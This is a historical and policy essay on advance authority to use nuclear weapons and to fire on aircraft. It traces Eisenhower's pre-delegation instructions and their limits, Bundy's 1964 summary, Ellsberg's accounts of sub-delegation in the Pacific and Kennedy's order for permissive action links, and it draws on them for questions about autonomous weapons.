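# Advance authority to use nuclear weapons and shoot down aircraft, and what it suggests for limits on autonomous weapons

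## What advance authority to use force is, and why governments grant it

A government grants advance authority to use force when it decides, before any attack, who may shoot and when. Ordinarily, a leader considers the specific case before ordering an act as grave as firing a nuclear weapon or shooting down an airliner. With advance authority, another person or a machine applies conditions the leader has already set.

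By the end of 1959, a few senior American commanders held written permission from President Eisenhower to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him. A commander who used this permission would be carrying out a choice that someone absent had made earlier, as would a device that launches a missile when a sensor reading, such as ground shock, passes a set value. But a commander can disbelieve a report, and these commanders were expected to be ready to do so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, an undated paper of the Eisenhower years addressed to the head of the American bomber force, made each commander responsible for seeing that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Nobody can give a sensor that instruction, so its designer can only choose the threshold carefully and perhaps add a second sensor.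 The closest real system to such a device was the Soviet Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter on nuclear and cyber command, describes it as providing for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike.

### Terms

The general's position is called pre-delegation, which is authority that a leader gives a subordinate in advance to use force, usually nuclear, without a new order. Standing authority is a broader term for any advance authorization that remains in effect until someone withdraws it, whether the weapon is a hydrogen bomb or a fighter's cannon.

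A standing permission lets a person act once the condition holds but leaves the person free not to. An automatic trigger is a rule or device under which the action follows once the system registers the condition, unless someone stops it. Orders to a human can formally create an automatic trigger, as when a gunner must fire at anything that crosses a line. The distinction is less clear in practice. Feaver and Geers worry that pre-delegation itself brings some automaticity, and a commander who expects to lose his weapons unless he fires them has less freedom than his written orders allow.

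The unlocking condition is the fact or judgment that must hold before anyone may use the authority. It may be a fact, such as the president's death, or a judgment, such as whether there is time to ask permission. The officer who makes that judgment also acts on it. A false alarm occurs when the condition appears to hold but does not.

The scope of an authorization is the set of limits on who may act, against what, where, with which weapons and for how long. Sub-delegation, which means passing delegated authority further down the chain of command, can give that authority to people the leader never had in mind. Armed forces write many of these limits into rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how they may use force. Engagement authority is the right of an officer or official to order fire on a particular target.

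The directive for the first atomic bombings left a gap in scope because it set no limit on the number of bombs and no end date. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this July 1945 directive to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. It told the 509th Composite Group to drop its first bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August. More bombs were to follow on the same targets as soon as the project staff had them ready. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive, and Knight-Boyle finds strong signs that President Truman had no part in executing it. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) recounts that on 10 August, the day after the second bomb, Truman ordered that no further atomic bombing take place without his explicit authority. Presidential control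 of American nuclear weapons arguably began when Truman halted this standing order, which others had written.

The National Security Council put that control in writing in 1948, and a Defense Department report to Congress reaffirmed in 2024 that the president remains the sole authority. Pre-delegation is an exception to this norm, though Wellerstein points out that it also depends on the norm, since someone must hold the authority before delegating it. Government lawyers seem to have worried little about whether a president may lawfully delegate this authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) found no constitutional or statutory basis for treating nuclear weapons differently from other weapons in this respect. One statute requires the president to publish delegations in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The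 study argued that this requirement cannot bind him when he acts as commander in chief, and according to Feaver and Geers, no nuclear delegation ever appeared there. As a result, Congress's own researchers, writing for a congressional committee, could not establish whether any president had delegated the authority.

### Two reasons for granting it

An attack may arrive before an order to respond to it. General Earl Partridge, a former head of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches and defends North American airspace, told the *New York Times* in October 1958, in an account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that bombers might come in so fast that NORAD headquarters would learn of the decision to answer with nuclear weapons well after somebody had made it. The need for speed had already pushed the authority below the general who nominally held it, and the officer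 who ordered the first nuclear shot of a third world war might be a division commander, a brigadier or major general.

The attack may also cut communications or kill the leader. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cited the first danger to justify the whole arrangement, calling it an emergency measure that recognized that "communications may be disrupted by an attack". According to a 1978 Defense Science Board study, which Feaver and Geers quote, a president who was in Washington when the attack came could command the forces until it killed him or try to escape and survive, but could not do both. Britain dealt with the same problem by locking a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe aboard each missile submarine. The letter told the commander what to do if nuclear war broke out.

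People often treat broken communications and lack of time as a single reason for advance authority, but they call for different remedies. When communications fail, a government has reason to trust a person at the other end, who may still have time to think. When time is short, that person may also be too slow, and the same reasoning that justified moving the decision from the president to a general then justifies moving it from the general to a machine. Feaver and Geers apply this reasoning to cyber attacks, where the damage is often complete before a commander can weigh any evidence. They suggest that the equivalent of pre-delegation there might be an automated authority to respond. They accept it most readily for defensive measures such as blocking hostile traffic, and expect a counterattack to need people and planning anyway.

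Governments have other ways to prepare for a leader being killed or cut off, but Feaver and Geers think they are worse than pre-delegation. The US presidential line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. One strike on Washington could kill most of these people, and few of the survivors would know how to run a nuclear war. Letting military command pass automatically down the ranks has a weak legal basis and could leave the country with several acting commanders in chief as communication links failed and recovered. Communications that survive every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive, if they could be built at all. Pre-delegation needs a document and some briefings. The president can make it as tight or as loose as he likes and can take back command once communications are restored, so Feaver and Geers call it "essentially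 free" by comparison, which is true of its financial cost.

### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver's always/never dilemma, which he and Geers trace to his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), makes the other costs easier to see. Political leaders demand that nuclear weapons always work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never go off by accident or without proper authority. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, by Milan, reprints a page of *The Limits of Safety* (1993) in which Scott Sagan concluded that the military had been "asked to do the impossible". He thought the American services had done the job less well than the public knew, but better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

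It is a dilemma because many measures that serve one demand work against the other. A permissive action link, which is a coded lock on the weapon, helps with "never" because a rogue crew without the code cannot easily arm the bomb. But if the only people with the code die in the first strike, the bomb is useless and "always" has failed. Pre-delegation has the opposite effect. Feaver and Geers explain that the commander must be able to act when every link to his superiors is dead, so he must already have everything a legitimate launch order requires, including the means to open any lock. He can therefore also make an illegitimate order look legitimate to everyone below him. His integrity is the safeguard against this, and although the armed forces spend a great deal on selecting and checking such people, Feaver and Geers still count the risk as real. They also add a third demand, civilian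 control stricter than for ordinary weapons, and judge that pre-delegation serves "always" at the expense of the other two.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes the authority to use a weapon from the physical ability to use it, a distinction that the word "delegation" tends to blur. A crew may be able to fire a weapon without having permission to do so. If orders stop coming, a force can "fail safe", meaning that nothing happens, or "fail deadly", meaning that whoever holds the weapons can still use them. Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability at some point and that states differ mainly in when. The United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War, when submarine crews could launch even after losing contact with Washington. Pakistan would probably do so early in a crisis, and China very late, perhaps only after a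 nuclear attack on it. Narang admits that these timings are partly guesswork, because states guard their command systems closely.

Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that a state which enables lower-level commanders to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has formally crossed a red line, because the preparations that keep weapons ready at every moment also make unintended escalation easier. The American case is evidence against a simple version of this claim, since the United States delegated early and widely and no commander fired. But the Soviet attack that would have allowed commanders to use this authority never came. The Cold War therefore offers some evidence about "never" (preventing unauthorized use) and almost none about "always" (ensuring weapons can be used when authorized), or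 about how a commander would have judged whether the condition was met with missiles in the air.

### Civil aircraft and Article 3 bis

The evidence on aircraft is less hypothetical because governments have fired on them, including many civil planes. One rule of international law deals directly with civil planes. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, signed in Chicago in 1944, applies to civil aircraft but not to state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs and police service. As first written, it had no article on shooting at civil aircraft.

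On 1 September 1983, local time, Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, met in extraordinary session in Montreal and on 10 May 1984 unanimously adopted ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. NZPA-Reuter's *Ban on shooting at civil planes approved* reported that even the Soviet delegation joined in the applause. Under the new Article 3 bis, the parties accept that states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or endanger the people on board when intercepting one. The article does not change states' rights and duties under the UN Charter, including the right to self-defense against armed attack, and lawyers have argued ever since over how broad that exception is.

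ICAO's 1984 protocol needed 102 ratifications and came into force only on 1 October 1998. The delay may matter less than it seems. The news agency called the vote the first ban of its kind, but in the protocol's preamble, states said they wanted to "reaffirm" the principle. If the principle is older than Article 3 bis, a state that never ratified may still be bound by it. ICAO treats the prohibition as still in full force. In a recent statement it cited the article alongside a newer assembly resolution and warned of a heightened risk that civil aircraft will become targets or fly into crossfire. A government that writes a standing order authorizing force against civil aircraft therefore has to argue that the prohibition does not apply.

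### Questions for every case

The same questions apply to generals with nuclear weapons and to pilots following a hijacked airliner. Feaver and Geers ask some of them, such as how far down the chain of command the authority should go, how much latitude it should leave, and how it returns to civilians.

1. Who holds the authority, and may the holder pass it on?
2. What unlocks it? A condition that two people could check separately is safer than one that rests on a single officer's sense of urgency.
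3. What targets and places does it cover? Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons. An air-defense missile is useful for only a few minutes, and a mistaken shot would explode mostly over the defender's own side, with less pressure on the enemy to strike back.
4. Must the holder first try to consult? The answer can vary within one set of rules. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) let commanders skip the call when delay would stop them from preventing an imminent attack by air or sea, but required every effort to reach the president before retaliation against the Soviet Union.
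5. When does it lapse? The Joint Chiefs of Staff made the authority effective only until communication with the president, or whoever was empowered to act for him, became possible again. Feaver and Geers doubt that anyone could manage the handover cleanly in a fast-moving crisis.
6. What must the holder report, and to whom? Without a report the leader has no way to learn how officers actually read the condition, including on the occasions when they decided not to fire.
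7. What happens after an error? The state may change the rule, or it may only blame the person who applied it.

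## Eisenhower's instructions on using nuclear weapons without a presidential order, 1956–1960

Eisenhower first delegated nuclear authority to the officers who defended American airspace, because they would have the least time to ask for it. In August 1954 he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel of outside experts studying surprise attack. The panel's report of February 1955 recommended that nuclear warheads become "the major armament" of American air defense. *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) explains the reasoning behind this recommendation. It comes from the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records.

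Antiaircraft weapons had trouble hitting fast bombers at high altitude. A nuclear warhead would destroy a bomber and its bombs even if it narrowly missed. Defenders also had to fire as soon as warning systems had identified the attackers, while the bombers were still far from their targets. The panel thought that officers could hardly get the president's permission in the short, hectic period after detection and still have time to react, so it asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

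The panel also thought the weapons would do little harm on the ground, because the warheads were small and would explode high up. Firing all of them would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb. In July 1957, five volunteer Air Force officers and a photographer stood in the Nevada desert while a Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, exploded 18,000 feet above them. But an officer who mistook another aircraft for a bomber could still have killed the people aboard.

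Eisenhower signed the air-defense authorization on 18 April 1956. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, later summarized its terms in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Under specified conditions, officers could use nuclear weapons against air attack over the United States and its territories and in the coastal identification zones, the strips of offshore airspace where aircraft must identify themselves. Censors have removed a third item from Lay's list. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, which reproduces later orders to the Atlantic commander, shows that the armed forces put the authorization into effect through interception procedures dated 7 December 1956. Those procedures also carried out a 1952 policy on engaging hostile aircraft, so the nuclear permission was added to rules that air-defense crews already had.

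Officials intended the authorization to stay secret, but in September 1957 *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Partridge, who then led the Continental Air Defense Command, whether he needed the president's permission to fire an atomic rocket. He said yes, but that the president had already given it for "any weapon at our disposal if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He added that he would probably be on the phone to people when the weapon went off.

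The interview drew little attention until the *New York Times* cited it in October 1958. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, then demanded an explanation and learned that the Pentagon had cleared the original article. A month before his inquiry, the Pentagon had sent out a broadly worded message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject. Partridge had disregarded it because he could not tell whether it applied to his command, and Quarles told Eisenhower that he sympathized with Partridge. The unclear message led only to a newspaper story, but by then Eisenhower was trying to remove similar vagueness from far more dangerous orders.

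### From the 1957 authorization to the commanders' orders

Eisenhower began the wider project in March 1956 by asking the State and Defense departments for a policy on advance authorization, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). That year's national security policy, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, treated nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal and left the president to decide on any advance authorization.

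A draft followed in February 1957. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes the circumstances it covered as very broad, since they included a hostile attack nearly anywhere. A commander could act if he could not get a decision from the president, or if he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. On 15 May, the State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut him off from the president.

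Eisenhower approved the general authorization on 22 May 1957. Lay compared it with the 1956 version, which dealt only with air attack. The new one also covered attack by sea, the defense of US forces in foreign countries and international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It had no immediate effect. The Defense Department first had to write implementing instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and the president had to approve the result, a process that took until 1959.

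The departments brought their disagreements to Eisenhower on 27 June 1958. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes the meeting from the notes of General Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary. Eisenhower objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that a fast response might require "greater delegation". Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory or even try to expel American forces.

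Eisenhower settled part of this by ordering that no commander use nuclear weapons to defend forces abroad in violation of an agreement with the host country. He also told the State Department to review those agreements and act on any that stopped American forces from defending themselves. One clause had made a particular use of the weapons "subject to the consent" of the country concerned. The redraft made that use subject to applicable agreements, if any, so an ally without a suitable agreement could lose its say. Lay pointed out that this was a significant change, but Eisenhower had no difficulty with the new wording.

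At the same June meeting, Eisenhower considered a plan to fire nuclear antiaircraft weapons at drones over the Gulf of Mexico. He said he would reconsider if Cuba or Mexico objected, and a month later, on Dulles's advice, he approved moving or canceling the test. Officers could fire the same types of weapon in war without asking him, even though a peacetime test over the sea required his attention and checking with neighboring countries.

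On 10 September Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's special assistant for national security, flew up to go through the revised draft with him aboard the *Barbara Ann*. The State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* records an hour and a half of objections, many of them to single phrases.

Eisenhower was still uneasy on 19 December, when officials brought him a new version of the letter. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*, he asked what would happen if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and whether the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to treat as a major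 attack on the fleet. Quarles replied that the letter only set out principles and that each commander's separate instructions would deal with such contingencies. Eisenhower let the point go but kept the letter for further study instead of approving it that day. Most of the commanders' instructions are still secret, so it is impossible to say whether they ever settled his question about the carrier.

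Eisenhower approved the general instructions by early 1959, subject to revision, and officials kept revising them until May 1960. On 2 November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles as deputy secretary of defense, about the danger of "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He wanted to approve the wording of any supplementary guidance himself. He also asked Gates to meet the commanders in person to make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. Late that year he approved the orders from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands. The National Security Archive dates these papers to about December 1959.

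### The limits

A commander could act only when the urgency of time and circumstances "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or whoever was empowered to act for him. Eisenhower asked for the word "clearly" at the September 1958 meeting. With that word added, a commander could no longer act merely because he thought a call might take too long, but the commander who wanted to fire still judged whether the standard was met.

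The condition for retaliating against an attack on the United States was stricter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the head of Strategic Air Command that retaliation required the president's order unless immediate communication between the president and responsible Defense Department officials had become impossible. The commander's role began only if he could not reach the Joint Chiefs either. The National Security Archive (2001) adds that the general instructions also let the secretary of defense order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor, which placed a civilian between the president and the generals.

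The February 1957 draft ruled out using nuclear weapons to defend against a minor attack or an attack on minor forces. By August 1958 the drafters had defined "attack" as a hostile assault large enough to pose "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country's security or to its larger forces. The later instructions required an air or surface attack on "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". A commander would have had to judge the enemy's purpose in the first minutes of a battle.

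Examples in the instructions could undermine the definition of an attack. The August draft counted a submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged as an attack. Lay remarked that the drafters had presumably taken one such penetration as enough evidence of hostile intent. Eisenhower emphatically rejected the example. He said the navy had other ways of dealing with a submarine once it had found one, and he compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea. Lay also questioned a rule that let commanders assume an unidentified attacker belonged to the Sino-Soviet bloc. He suggested that in a Middle Eastern war, the submarine or aircraft might come from a country in the region.

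**Size, number and place.** The February 1957 draft allowed a commander to use only the size and number of weapons necessary, and only on necessary military targets. Gray likewise told Eisenhower in December 1958 that retaliation would be just enough to remove the local threat. Eisenhower gave China as an example. He thought American forces might hit the bases that threatened them but would not go as far as hitting Chungking "with big weapons".

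The August 1958 draft allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against all elements of the attacking forces, including those inside Sino-Soviet territory. Lay saw that with long-range weapons this "defense" could amount to retaliation. Eisenhower had the passage tightened because he did not want an attack on American forces overseas to authorize a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union when the continental United States was neither involved nor threatened. By December the rule let commanders pursue an attacker into any territory, but into the Soviet Union only if the enemy had attacked the United States.

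It is harder to establish whether the final orders kept the limit on size and number. The State Department text of the Atlantic commander's orders lists three limitations, but censors have removed all but the opening words of each. Under the second, the commander "may not expend nuclear weapons for" something, and the third concerns "any expenditure" under the instructions. These openings would fit the draft's rules on minor attacks and on the size and number of weapons, but they would also fit other rules.

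The Atlantic orders show one way to end the authority in practice once the commander could reach the president again. The commander had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. The first American intercontinental missiles were entering service just as the Joint Chiefs issued these orders. Because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled, the authority to use one could lapse only before launch.

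Eisenhower wanted the instructions to do more than warn commanders not to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In September 1958 he refused to accept the section on retaliation until it specified a means of authentication. He recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. He wanted it to be very clear that a commander "in fact knew" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had taken place.

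The Joint Chiefs' orders to Strategic Air Command accordingly required authentication through procedures that the president had approved. The Atlantic orders show what such a procedure could look like. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and use them to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. The section on retaliation refers to an earlier paragraph, apparently in this passage, for authenticating the attack.

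If that reading is right, the Atlantic commander could treat prolonged silence as evidence of a nuclear strike. Checking every channel would have protected him against mistaking a broken cable or a failed transmitter for a strike, but less so against a cause that silenced many channels at once. Silence on every channel also falls short of the knowledge Eisenhower had asked for. Several passages are missing, so there may have been further checks.

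In June 1958 Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The departments were to make three copies of the general text, and each commander would receive his own orders sealed. Burr thinks the secrecy may also have served to limit the risks. But it removed one possible check on a commander, because subordinates who had never seen the limits could not notice that he was exceeding them.

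**No sub-delegation without approval.** The 1957 authorization could extend down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The commander of the US Seventh Army in Germany, a numbered field army, was at this lower limit. Burr's 1998 commentary for the National Security Archive uses him as the example of an officer to whom, by December 1958, nobody could pass the authority without specific presidential approval. Eisenhower had also insisted in September on personally approving the commanders who could order retaliation, because he thought it was not enough to leave the choice to the Defense Department.

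### Bundy's four situations

President Johnson approved updated instructions in March 1964, and they were revised again in 1968. The National Security Archive describes the 1964 version as "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. The clearest summary of the whole scheme is *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, which Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote on 23 September 1964. It reduces the 1964 instructions to four situations.

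| Situation | Duty to consult the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the imminent attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the imminent attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
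| Nuclear attack on the United States that has taken place | Every effort to contact him | The Soviet Union, by strategic attack |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or in foreign territory | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy attributed the difference in consultation to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. A commander did not necessarily hold all four permissions. The orders to Strategic Air Command covered attack by sea, the defense of forces abroad, and retaliation. The orders in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* list only the defense of forces abroad and retaliation. The 1956 authorization still governed air defense.

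Suppose that radar stations report bombers approaching the United States from the north. The air-defense commander must decide whether they are hostile and whether he has time to call the president and still stop them. If he doesn't have time, he may fire nuclear weapons at them without calling. If he does, under Bundy's wording he has no reason to skip the call, although in 1957 Partridge had described a looser rule in which a hostile aircraft in the system was enough to allow him to fire. Under either rule, he may not attack the airfields the bombers came from. If he fires because he misread the radar, he sets off a nuclear explosion high over North America, but no weapon lands on Soviet soil.

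If some bombers get through and drop nuclear weapons on an American city, the third row applies, and different people make the decision. The head of Strategic Air Command must make every effort to reach the president. He may order a strategic attack on the Soviet Union only if that effort fails and the attack on the city has been authenticated. The duty to consult is much stricter because the permitted destruction has grown from a group of aircraft to the targets of a strategic nuclear war.

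In the second example, which is Burr's, Warsaw Pact forces suddenly invade West Germany and overwhelm the American troops there using only conventional weapons. The European commander must first judge that this is a major assault on major forces, and he must respect any applicable agreement with the West German government. He must then try to reach the president, but only as far as is consistent with preserving his command, so the rule requires less effort if he is losing quickly. If he cannot get through, he may use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces. Under the rule Quarles described in 1958, he could pursue them into East Germany or Poland, but not into the Soviet Union.

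### A nuclear answer to a conventional attack

In the German example, a general decides that the United States will use nuclear weapons first. The drafters knew that the instructions allowed this. Eisenhower asked in December 1958 whether the instructions applied only when the enemy used nuclear weapons, and Gray told him that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. According to Burr's 1998 commentary for the National Security Archive, presidents of the period thought a crisis involving forces abroad, such as one over Berlin, was among the most plausible causes of a war with the Soviet Union. One of the most likely occasions for using the instructions was therefore a crisis in which the enemy might not have used nuclear weapons.

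This rule can be defended as a way to prevent war altogether. American and NATO plans in the 1950s already called for early use of nuclear weapons in a major battle in Central Europe, and a Soviet leader who believed in those plans could not expect to win with tanks. But if the nuclear response depended on a telephone line to Washington, he might hope to overrun the American forces before the order came. Burr finds the authorization wholly consistent with Eisenhower's idea of deterrence. Eisenhower had reservations about it, but he tolerated the risks because he judged that the Soviets would not choose to destroy themselves.

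The argument works better for the public war plans than for the secret instructions. Six or seven commanders could read the instructions but were forbidden to show them to anyone, so the instructions could not by themselves frighten Moscow. They could only make the public threat easier to carry out. If deterrence failed, or if a border clash grew into an unplanned battle, they also made it easier for a commander under attack to start a nuclear war.

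Peter Roman, a political scientist, called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger" in the title of a 1998 study in the journal *Security Studies*. Burr considers it the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions, although Roman wrote it just before that year's main declassifications. Roman asked why civilian leaders had "willingly reduced their control" over something so critical and accepted the greater danger. Burr still found the question challenging in 2001, after reading instructions that Roman had not been able to see.

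The records give part of an answer. Eisenhower trusted his senior commanders not to exceed their orders, and he seems to have regarded drafting the instructions as his way of keeping control. From June 1958 to late 1959 he reviewed drafts and repeatedly had the wording tightened. This counts against Roman's metaphor as a description of the retaliation rules, which let a commander act only after he had confirmed an attack and failed to reach his superiors. The metaphor fits air defense much better, since Burr himself calls the authorized use there "almost automatic".

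The criticism is strongest for Europe. Eisenhower's main protection against a wider war was the ban on hitting the Soviet Union in response to an attack on forces abroad. That ban could work only if Soviet leaders also agreed to keep a nuclear war within Europe, and Burr notes that their public statements rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war. If they responded to the European commander's use of nuclear weapons with a nuclear attack on the United States, the third row of the table would apply. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American national nuclear war plan drawn up in 1960, also worked against keeping a war limited, because it assumed massive use of nuclear weapons in an initial attack. Burr could not determine how the plan was supposed to fit with the delegated authority.

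### What the government still withholds

The general instructions run to 23 pages. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which reviews refusals to declassify documents, released them in April 2001 with some passages removed. Apparently the Defense Department's member objected to full release because some of the text related to war plans still in effect. The withheld details include the list of people allowed to know about the instructions.

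Much less of the commanders' own orders is public. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff paper for Strategic Air Command, censors withheld three full pages and most of the operational limits on retaliation. The Atlantic paper is missing six pages. The paper for the European commander, who would have had to judge a conventional assault in Germany, is missing four full pages and even its subject line. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a report on the first releases in 1998, quoted a National Security Council official who said the White House would not comment on pre-delegation, and cited unnamed sources who said some elements of it still existed.

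A line runs across the text on each page of the commanders' papers, and Burr suggests that later documents may have replaced them.

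## How the nuclear instructions were spread, denied and revised, 1961–1968

On 30 January 1961, ten days after he started work in the White House, McGeorge Bundy sent President Kennedy a memorandum warning him about the nuclear instructions that Eisenhower had left in force. The State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* describes the memorandum's subject as existing National Security Council policies that needed review. According to the National Security Archive, Bundy warned of the danger of "decisions-in-advance" and said that a subordinate commander who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and could not reach Kennedy might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

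Bundy's example covers a nuclear attack, but it also fits the West German case, in which an American general could answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. Kennedy let the instructions stand, and that permission apparently remained in force until October 1968.

### Sub-delegation in the Pacific

The main account of how far the authority spread comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret study of the Vietnam War. Around 1960 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. RAND lent him to a navy study of how officers at every level would react to an order to carry out the war plans. Through this work he became a consultant to Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific.

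In an interview that Naked Capitalism (2017) reposted, Ellsberg said that every Cold War president had delegated authority to theater commanders in case communications failed. He said he knew by 1961 that Felt had passed his authority to the Seventh Fleet and other commanders, who had passed it further down. In GPAX's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, a digest of his 2017 book, Ellsberg describes losing contact with Washington as a daily occurrence in the Pacific.

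On an ordinary day in the Pacific, officers could be unable to reach their superiors for some hours, which already met part of the condition for using nuclear weapons under the advance authority. They then had only to decide whether an attack had happened. The Pacific orders are not public, but if they let a commander treat silence as a sign of attack, as the Atlantic orders apparently did, a routine radio failure would have looked like evidence of an attack.

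Ellsberg's most detailed example is the air base at Kunsan in South Korea. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reported him as saying that in 1960 a major there had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb and targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg told the story again in Fresh Air's *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (2017). The commander believed he could send his planes up on his own authority if he thought they were in danger, for example after hearing of an explosion at another base. The pilots were to fly to a rendezvous point, circle, and come home unless they received a positive order to attack.

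Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if they heard nothing. They would be flying to the rendezvous in a real alert for the first time, and they would know that a destroyed base could not call them. The commander thought most of them would come back. He said that if one went ahead, "they might as well all go", because war would be under way. The procedure was supposed to fail safe, but it worked only if every pilot took silence as an order to return.

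Ellsberg also found no message that could stop an attack once a crew had received an authenticated order to go. The Atlantic orders, by contrast, told the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them. If Ellsberg was right about the Pacific, a president who regained contact with forces there could not have recalled even planes that were still hours from their targets.

Eisenhower had objected to passing the authority down in this way. Numbered fleets such as the Seventh were the lowest level that could receive it, and by December 1958 even they needed his specific approval. Ellsberg maintained that the theater commanders delegated further with Eisenhower's authorization. That could be true of the Seventh Fleet, if Eisenhower approved the delegation and the document is still secret. It seems much less likely that he approved delegation to a major at Kunsan, several ranks below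 the lowest level he had considered.

This account rests largely on Ellsberg's testimony. He copied his notes on nuclear planning along with the Pentagon Papers and gave them to his brother, who hid them in a trash dump. Tropical Storm Doria scattered the dump in 1971, and two years of searching did not recover the notes. Documents released since 1998 support what Ellsberg told reporters in 1977, that Eisenhower had delegated nuclear authority and that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed it. They do not confirm what he said about Felt's subordinates.

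The Kunsan story is better evidence of what the major believed than of what anyone had authorized. But a mistaken belief would have been just as dangerous, and secrecy made one more likely. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, so an officer at a remote base could have heard that the authority existed without learning its limits.

### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link, a coded lock, could make it physically difficult for such an officer to use a bomb. On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered these locks for nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about "an Ally seizing a weapon" and about a psychotic trying to fire one. Kennedy and Bundy had stopped sending weapons to NATO Europe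 until plans for the locks were under way.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims in an attached memorandum, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

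Existing safeguards partly met the first aim. The fourth would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone psychotic and would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons.

Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which kept the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that could not take this device would have a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs for nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles in safes that could destroy their contents. Kennedy chose the broadest of the five programs Wiesner offered. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

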